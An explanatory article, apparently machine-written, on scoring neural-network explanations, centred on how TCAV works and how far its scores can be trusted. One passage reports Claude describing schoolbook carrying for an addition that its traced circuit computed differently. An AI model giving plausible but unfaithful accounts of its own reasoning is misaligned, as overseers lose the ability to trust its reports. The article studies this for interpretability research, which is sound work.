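# Scoring explanations of neural networks, and whether one number can measure their quality

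## Explanations of neural networks and what it means to score them

Interpretability, also known as explainable AI, is the study of why machine-learning models behave as they do. Its methods produce explanations such as a heat map over an image, a list of words that pushed a decision one way, a diagram of a model's internal parts, or a sentence in English. Different methods often explain the same behaviour differently, so researchers score explanations numerically to compare methods and decide which explanations to believe. Researchers disagree about whether one number is enough for this.

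### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error.

The network computes in stages called layers. In an image classifier, the first layer turns the brightness values of the pixels into a new list of numbers, the second layer turns that list into another, and so on. The last layer produces one number for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine", and the class with the highest number is the network's answer. A language model works similarly, but its input is text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and its output is a number for each possible next token.

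A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, and each position in that list of numbers is a neuron. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A large language model's activations run to billions of values, as *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes, and none of them is labeled. A researcher can therefore see every number in a network without knowing why it classified a picture as a zebra.

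A gradient measures how strongly an output responds to a small change in something that feeds into it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a function of two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and −2, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. The gradient of this function is the same everywhere, but the gradient of a deep network varies from input to input, so it describes only small changes around the input where it was computed. Researchers can compute gradients with respect to the pixels or the activations of any layer between them and the output.

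### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of an input an importance value. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their method, LIME, switches off parts of the input at random and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the variations closest to the original input. Attributions for images are usually heat maps, also called saliency maps.

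People's questions about a network are often hard to answer in terms of pixels. A concept score concerns an idea that a person chooses, such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method that can measure how much a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes.

Other explanations concern the network's internal parts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write short descriptions of neurons in an older model, GPT-2. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes one description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe learned features instead. They obtain these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that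 rewrites a list of activations using a few entries from a longer list of features (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*).

A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a particular behaviour. The AI company Anthropic describes one from its model Claude in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of work that includes Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for "Dallas is in Texas" became active and connected to features for "the capital of Texas is Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

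The last kind of explanation is a statement in words. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods and a user who asks why it labelled one picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. Miller phrased the question as a contrast because social scientists find that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another.

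Newer tools generate statements directly from activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what secret word that model has learned to hint at but never state. A natural language autoencoder, as defined in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), pairs two language models: one turns an activation into a short English text, and the other rebuilds the activation from the text. The outputs of both tools are easier to read than other explanations, but many are wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that even improved oracles "still hallucinate frequently", and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders' texts contain false claims about the model's input at a rate that does not fall with training.

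### What a score is

A score, or metric, is a rule that takes a model, some data and an explanation and returns a number. For attributions, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, write it as

Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ) = q

where f is the model, x an input, ŷ the model's output for that input, Φ the explanation method and τ the settings of the score itself. The result, q, is one number that estimates quality.

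A common score for explanations of text classifiers is comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as s(x) − s(x without R), where R is the set of words that the explanation marks as important and s is the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction. This probability should fall when the words that the prediction depended on are removed. Suppose a model reads a medical record and assigns "flu" a probability of 0.90, but only 0.35 after a researcher deletes "sneeze" and "headache". An explanation that marked those two words scores 0.55, while one that marked "the" and "patient" might score 0.02.

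Neuron descriptions need a different scoring rule. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the description, had it predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, and compared the predictions with the real activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a version in which the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means chance, and −1 means the predictions are exactly reversed.

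An explanation's score can depend on the data used to test it. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine "el" in Spanish could represent "doctor" or "male". Both descriptions make identical predictions on those sentences, so they get the same score under any method based on prediction, although only "doctor" implies that the model infers gender from profession. Telling them apart requires new sentences, in which some doctors are not men or some men are not doctors.

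All these rules test explanations indirectly. A researcher can grade a classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Grading an explanation this way would require the true explanation, which Hedström and colleagues point out is generally unavailable for a neural network. Even artificial datasets in which the relevant pixels are known do not fully solve the problem, since the model may have learned to rely on something else. Scores therefore test for consequences that a true explanation ought to have. Shanklin and colleagues show that this leaves the designer of a score with choices that the general demand for accuracy does not settle: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

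### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A third property, usefulness, is how much better someone performs a task with the explanation than without it.

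Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show that explanations can be useful and plausible without being faithful. A tool explains a text classifier by highlighting words. When the classifier is right, the tool highlights random content words; when the classifier is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the decisions with the better-looking highlights, so they make fewer mistakes. The tool is useful, and its explanations are plausible whenever the classifier is right, but none are faithful, because the tool picks the highlights at random. The case is extreme, but any link between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, however the model makes its decisions.

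Plausible but unfaithful explanations also occur in practice. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. In the circuit they traced, however, one path approximated the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit. Judging Claude's description unfaithful relies on that circuit, which is itself an explanation, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts.

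Heat maps carry the same risk. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, which destroys what the network has learned, and then recomputed the maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model.

Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without matching what people expect. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals by the background, and the explanation for a husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the snow. A grader who checked whether the highlights fell on the animal would have marked this explanation down, even though it was correct and helpful. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted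 the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students saw the same pictures both times, so a second look may account for part of the change. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement or human-provided labels to test faithfulness, partly because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

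A faithful explanation can also be useless to the person who receives it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives two examples. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. A developer looking for the cause of a failure needs something more specific than "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which may be all that current circuit-discovery methods provide. Usefulness depends on the audience. According to the paper, clinicians need explanations in the terms of their own field, while policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system.

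### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** involves real users and the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, for instance, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations written by people as a baseline.
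- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would change the output.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. A formal definition, such as the number of terms in a model or the comprehensiveness formula, stands in for quality.

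Both cost and the directness of the evidence fall from the top of this list to the bottom. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formal proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, but also allow them when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. To find out which proxies to trust, they propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could reveal which tasks have similar needs. They admit the table would be expensive to fill, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

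The level of an evaluation also limits which property it can measure. An experiment with users at work measures usefulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example is a reason not to infer faithfulness from the result. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer measures plausibility. That mostly leaves formal tests to measure faithfulness, and those tests need their own justification.

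### What "a single number" can mean

The claim that a number measures an explanation's quality can be much stronger or weaker depending on what is meant. In the weakest sense, the number measures one property in one setting, as comprehensiveness does for one model and one set of texts. An explanation can score high on one property and much lower on others. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents an interface for inspecting AI-generated explanations of images, includes an explanation that scores a perfect 1.000 for concept attribution but 0.333 for visual fidelity and 0.479 for contrastiveness.

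Some scores are global, meaning that they summarise many inputs. The TCAV score for stripes and zebras is global because it covers a whole class of pictures, but it describes the model rather than grading an explanation. Researchers can make grades global by averaging them. *CBX-Bench* (2026) does this for concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that route their decisions through human-defined concepts. Five AI judges each give an explanation a mark from 1 to 9, and the benchmark adds the marks, rescales the total to run from 0 to 1, and averages over all the images in a dataset. This average discards information about how the grades vary between images. A method that earns 0.75 on every image gets the same average as one that earns 1 on three-quarters of them and 0 on the rest, a difference that might matter a lot to a doctor using one of them.

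The most ambitious claim is that a number is general-purpose, meaning that it ranks explanations of every kind for every use. Heat maps, circuits and sentences would then be ranked on the same scale, and the top-ranked explanation would be the best choice for a doctor, an engineer or an auditor. *CBX-Bench* does part of this, ranking models whose explanations differ in format and vocabulary, but it covers only one family of models.

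The dispute is mainly about general-purpose scores. One view is that there is a single principled measure that can apply to every kind of explanation. Another is that each task needs one agreed success rate, which shows how well an explanation serves that task. A third is that explanation quality has several parts and cannot be reduced to one number.

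## How TCAV tests whether a model uses a human-defined concept

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, summarizes how a network treats a whole class of pictures in one number between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues designed it so that people with little knowledge of machine learning could test any concept they chose on a trained network without retraining it. They also wanted to interpret entire classes "with a single quantitative measure", whereas a heat map covers one picture at a time.

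In a conference talk, Kim and colleagues illustrated the need for concepts with a picture that a network had classified as a cash machine. A viewer might want to know whether the person in the picture or the person's glasses affected the classification, and whether they do so in other cash machine pictures, but a heat map does not answer these questions directly.

### From example pictures to a direction

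An analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it. For stripes, the analyst could collect photographs of striped objects, plus a set of random photographs for comparison. The examples do not have to come from the network's training data, and the network does not need a class called "striped". In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

The analyst feeds both sets of pictures through the network and records each picture's activations at one layer. In an image network, these form a grid with several values at each position, so the analyst puts them in a single list. If the list has m numbers, each picture is a point in m-dimensional space.

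TCAV then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the label "striped" if the total exceeds a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to this boundary, called its normal, which points towards the striped examples. Scaling this vector to a length of 1 gives the concept activation vector, or CAV.

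The original code uses a linear support vector machine as its default classifier and also offers logistic regression, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). A simpler alternative is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures.

Kim and colleagues checked whether CAVs matched the intended concepts by using them to sort other pictures. They trained a CAV on pictures of CEOs and ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with it. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They also generated images that aligned strongly with CAVs, and judged that the images for knitted textures, corgis and huskies looked like the right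 concepts. These checks rely on people's impressions. The CEO example illustrates that a CAV represents whatever distinguishes the example pictures, which may include clothing as well as occupation.

The classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether a layer contains information about the concept. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise colours accurately from any layer, while accuracy for people and objects was higher in later layers. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a concept and using it for a prediction. A layer could contain enough information to recognise stripes even if later layers did not use it to compute the zebra output, so TCAV needs a second measurement to test whether the model uses the concept.

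### Sensitivity and the score

The second measurement uses the gradient. Let a(x) be the layer's activations for a picture x, let h be the function that computes the zebra output from those activations, and let v be the CAV. The output here is the logit, the raw number for a class before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of a picture as

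S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The middle expression is the directional derivative, which is the change in the zebra output when the activations move a tiny distance ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The expression on the right gives the same answer without moving the activations. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the products. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, that the sign of the sensitivity depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive if the angle is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more.

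The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity. If X is the set of all pictures in the class, then

TCAV score = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of pictures in". Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and there are five zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity | Positive? |
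|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.4 + 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.08 + 0.12 | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 | −0.5 | no |
| 5 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.008 − 0.006 | 0.002 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The fifth picture counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is 400 times smaller. A slightly different CAV could make that sensitivity negative and lower the score to 0.6, which is one source of the instability that later versions of TCAV try to correct. Because only the signs count, the score would still be 0.8 if the fourth sensitivity were −50 instead of −0.5, although the average would fall from 0.14 to −9.76.

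Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a score could include the magnitude of the sensitivities, but they chose one that is easy to interpret across a class. Some software reports both the score and a magnitude. In a tutorial for Captum, an interpretability library, a variant of TCAV uses 50 zebra pictures to compare stripes with two sets of random pictures. At one layer, all 50 sensitivities are positive in both comparisons, so the score is 1 each time, but the magnitudes are 2.20 and 1.08.

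Wenkmann and Garreau explain that a TCAV score near 1 means the concept consistently pushes the network towards the class, a score near 0 means it consistently pushes the network away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score of 0.05 for dots and zebras would therefore be evidence that dots push the network away from "zebra", not that the network ignores them.

### The significance test

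A linear classifier produces a direction even if the "concept" is a random collection of pictures. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples but new random pictures. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The t-test divides the difference between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Suppose ten runs average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratio is about 1.6, too small to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. If the average were 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.1, the ratio would be about 12.6, which is very unlikely by chance. The test is two-sided, so an average well below 0.5 can also be significant.

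Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction. Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive, so the correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by 2, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025.

Passing the test means that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be small. If 500 runs averaged only 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio would be about 4.5 and the concept would pass easily. The ratio also depends on the number of runs, so the same average and standard deviation over ten runs would give a ratio of about 0.6.

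The test removed some implausible results. At one layer, the "dotted" concept had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

Researchers often compare a concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which they train on two sets of random pictures, instead of assuming that the neutral value is exactly 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that the average for random CAVs is often very close to 0.5. Li recommends at least ten random sets and gives a zebra example in which "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test and "dotted" did not. Zigzags look similar to a zebra's stripes, and comparing against random pictures is a poor way to tell two similar textures apart.

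### Relative CAVs

A relative CAV compares one concept directly with another, using examples of the second concept in place of random pictures. For example, a classifier that separates brown hair from black hair gives a direction from black towards brown that leaves out what the two sets of pictures have in common. The comparison set can also combine several concepts. To test for stripes, Kim and colleagues suggest pooling pictures of dotted and meshed textures.

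Relative scores are easy to misread. With two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV and therefore the sign of every sensitivity. If stripes score 0.9 relative to dots, then dots score 0.1 relative to stripes, unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. The 0.1 means only that moving from stripes towards dots lowers the zebra output for most zebra pictures. Dots might still raise that output when compared with random pictures. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease, so those scores depend on the alternatives they chose.

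### Stripes, gender and race in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. Many of the results were unsurprising. Red was important for fire engines, huskies for dogsleds, and stripes for zebras. In their talk, they reported a score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras. Of the concepts they tried for dumbbells, arms were the most important. This fits an earlier result, in which other researchers found that an image generated to represent "dumbbell" included an arm holding the weight.

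Other results suggested social biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had classes for gender or race. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) had already reported that a similar network often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls, an association that TCAV quantified.

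Agreement between two methods is better evidence than either alone, but the cause of the association remains uncertain. Stock and Cisse's description includes red clothing, and a CAV trained on photographs of people might pick up clothing or background along with race. Stock and Cisse investigated a related bias more directly by finding pairs of similar photographs in which the main visible difference was the players' skin colour. Their network classified every picture of a black person in these pairs as "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. When TCAV suggests such a bias across a class, matched pairs are a way to check whether it changes particular decisions.

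The scores also varied by layer. The race concept affected "ping-pong ball" more strongly in layers closer to the output, whereas stripes already influenced "zebra" in earlier layers. Even for a single concept and class, TCAV produces a separate score for each layer the analyst tests.

In a small experiment, Kim and colleagues made images that the network misclassified as zebras. Some were random noise, and others were ordinary pictures of other things with changes too small to see. Both kinds produced a different pattern of TCAV scores from real zebra pictures. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores could help detect such attacks, but they do not consider the experiment sufficient for building a defence.

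### The caption experiment

Most of these findings matched what people expected or suspected, so they are weak evidence that TCAV is faithful. For a stronger test, Kim and colleagues set up a case where they knew roughly what the networks relied on. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption inside each picture. They trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab". With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify these pictures by the object, the caption or both.

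The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. High accuracy would indicate that the network used the object, and low accuracy that it needed the caption. The researchers also trained image CAVs on each class's pictures, and caption CAVs on captioned pictures with all pixels outside the caption randomly shuffled.

The TCAV scores broadly matched the accuracy results. For cabs, the networks remained accurate without captions at every noise level, and the score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept increased as the captions became noisier. This makes sense because captions that are often wrong are less useful for classifying images.

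This is the paper's best evidence for faithfulness, because the standard of comparison does not depend on what people find plausible. But the test used only four networks, and the reported results cover two of the three classes. The ground truth is approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A network could rely mainly on captions when they are present but still classify the object correctly when they are missing. The two concepts, objects and written words, were also unusually easy to separate, so success with them does not guarantee success with stripes and zigzags, or with two similar signs of disease.

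The researchers used the same networks to test whether heat maps could convey this information to people. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% caption noise, and completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of heat map. In each task, the participant saw four pictures with their heat maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the image and the caption were to the network. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

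The heat maps correctly conveyed which concept was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or rated the wrong one as more important. Participants were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one type of heat map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not.

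The experiment is strong evidence against using these maps to compare the importance of two concepts. It is weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, since the participants never saw TCAV scores and might have misread those too. The question also favoured TCAV because the researchers already knew which two concepts to compare, whereas someone investigating an unfamiliar network has to think of the right concepts first.

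### Diabetic retinopathy

Specialists often have concepts in mind. Kim and colleagues worked with a doctor to test a network that used photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form), and each depends on particular visible signs. At grade 1, for example, the only abnormality should be microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*).

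The TCAV scores for level 4 matched the doctor's judgment. They were high for scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina or inside the eye, and new blood vessels and fibrous growth. They were low for venous beading, an irregular swelling of the veins that the doctor did not associate with that level.

For level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as expected, but so did HMA, another sign involving aneurysms that is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and its reliance on HMA could explain why. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance at level 1. TCAV cannot make that change. Kim and colleagues do not report retraining the network to see whether the errors became less common, so HMA's score suggests a plausible cause but does not confirm it.

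In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim said that a doctor who treats the disease already had many hypotheses about what the network might be doing and was "so excited" that she could now test them with TCAV. This is encouraging, but the reaction comes from only one doctor.

Storås and Sundgaard later tried TCAV on a different network for the same disease and again found that most scores fitted the medical guidelines. Microaneurysms were most important at level 1, and new blood vessels at level 4. But at level 2, the highest score was for a type of abnormal vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3. They checked their data and found that several level 2 pictures did contain such vessels.

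In both studies, the researchers needed other evidence to interpret an unexpected score, because a mismatch with the guidelines could come from the network, the data or TCAV itself. A match could also be misleading, but researchers have less reason to investigate it.

Doctors also disagree about whether they want this kind of information. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed five gastroenterologists TCAV scores and other explanations for a network that separated normal from abnormal pictures of the digestive tract. Polyps scored 1 for abnormal pictures and 0 for normal ones, while surgical instruments failed the significance test. These results made medical sense, but only three of the five doctors had a positive view of the scores. One valued them as a check that the network was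 using the right patterns, while another thought they contained too little information.

### What the number claims

Suppose stripes have a score of 0.9 for zebras. This means that for 90% of the zebra pictures, moving one layer's activations slightly along the CAV would increase the zebra output. The CAV is the direction that separates a particular set of striped examples from a particular comparison set.

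A score of 0.9 means that the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 90% of the zebra pictures, not that stripes account for 90% of the network's decision. Scores for different concepts do not have to add up to 1, so stripes, grass and four legs could all score 0.9. The score also does not mean that stripes make the network 90% more likely to answer "zebra". Kim's informal description in *Quanta Magazine* is about how much the probability of a prediction increases, but the formula counts pictures and uses the logit. Moving along the CAV for stripes might raise the logit for "tiger" more than the one for "zebra", which could make "zebra" less probable even though the sensitivity is positive.

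A high score also does not establish that the network needs stripes to recognise a zebra. The derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but removing the stripes would be a large one. To learn the effect of removing them, a researcher would have to do so and run the network again, much as Kim and colleagues did with the captions.

In the documentation for their code, Kim and colleagues write that TCAV gives an explanation that is "generally true for a class of interest". There can still be exceptions within the class. If the score for zebras is 0.9, one zebra picture in ten does not have positive sensitivity to the concept. The score does not identify which pictures these are, so judging a single picture requires that picture's own sensitivity.

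The slides for the talk make a stronger claim, that TCAV measures a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it". The significance test cannot guarantee this in either direction. If a network represents a concept in a way that no linear boundary can separate, the concept could fail the test even though the network uses it. A concept could also pass because its example pictures share some other property that the network uses, such as the suits in the pictures of CEOs.

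## How far a TCAV score can be trusted

### Noise from the random pictures

TCAV can give different scores for the same network, class and concept, because each run draws different random pictures for comparison. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the score might be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so the concept would seem to matter only in the first. They analyzed how this variation depends on N, the number of random examples, when the concept examples stay the same.

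The variance of a CAV provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/N once N, the number of random examples, is large, so ten times as many examples cut the variance to about a tenth. The proof assumes, among other things, that the CAV approaches a fixed direction as N grows. The sensitivity of each picture is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text broadly agreed with the theory.

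The TCAV score does not always improve in the same way, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. In the earlier example with five zebra pictures, the CAV was (0.8, 0.6) and the score was 4/5. Suppose a new set of random pictures turns the CAV by about 16 degrees, to (0.6, 0.8).

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
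| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Only the fifth picture changes sign, but the score drops to 3/5.

More random examples might not solve this. Suppose the CAV approaches the direction halfway between these two, about (0.71, 0.71), as N grows. The fifth picture's sensitivity to that direction is zero. For any finite N, the CAV lands slightly to one side or the other about equally often, so the score switches between 0.8 and 0.6, and its standard deviation stays near 0.1 however large N becomes.

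Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. They argue these points explain why the variance of the TCAV score levelled off in most of their experiments, although they do not prove this as a theorem. The size of the remaining noise varied a lot. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the curve they fitted levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04. For one layer of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, it levels off at about 0.15.

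Averaging over s independent runs divides the variance of the score by s, so 100 runs would reduce the standard deviation in the zebra example from 0.1 to 0.01. This supports Kim and colleagues' practice of repeating the procedure. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest N to get a stable score from a fixed supply of random examples. For a stable CAV, they recommend a large N and the difference-of-means method, which is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. They do not recommend one value of N for every case, because the noise also depends on the layer and the software settings.

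A stable average can still mislead. In the zebra example, the average would be 0.7, a score that no single run produces. It also would not show that one picture in five has almost no sensitivity to stripes. An analyst can find such pictures by looking at the sizes of the sensitivities as well as their signs.

### Disagreement between layers

Some errors remain no matter how many examples the analyst collects. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies several of them with Elements, a dataset of artificial images containing small objects of different colours, shapes and textures. Each class follows a rule, such as "contains a striped triangle", so the researchers know which concepts an accurate network has to use.

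One problem is that CAVs for the same concept can have different effects in different layers. Let f be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activations, a, into a later layer's. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ from these two layers are equivalent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Adding v₁ to the earlier layer must therefore always change the later layer by the same amount. Neural networks rarely work like this. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, for example, so adding 1 to a value of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of −3 changes nothing. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if f combines a linear function with one that repeats exactly whenever the activations move by v₁, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also searched for the v₂ that best matched a stripes CAV in ResNet-50, and even the best match left some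 error.

To find out how often this affects conclusions, they calculated a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all the layers agree on whether the concept helps or hinders the class, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Layers therefore agreed in most cases. But the consistency was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the results on Elements and 14% on ImageNet, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the others.

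The accuracy of a CAV's classifier does not show which layer's TCAV score to trust. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in another, although shapes were recognisable with over 93% accuracy in both. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which takes more computation and can reveal a contradiction without resolving it.

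### Entangled concepts

A CAV can also represent a related concept along with the intended one. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, every red object was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together.

The researchers compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was zero or negative in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

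Even the small similarity in the second network affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored highly across several layers of the first network, as expected. In the second network, red scored highly too, although the rule for the class had not changed. That network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use red and that the score was misleading. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the training images and might have raised the logit without changing any classifications.

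They recommend checking whether the similarities between CAVs make sense. They tried this on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. Classifiers trained to distinguish pictures of these concepts from random pictures were only 50–65% accurate, where 50% is chance. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the random pictures were replaced with pictures in which the concept was absent.

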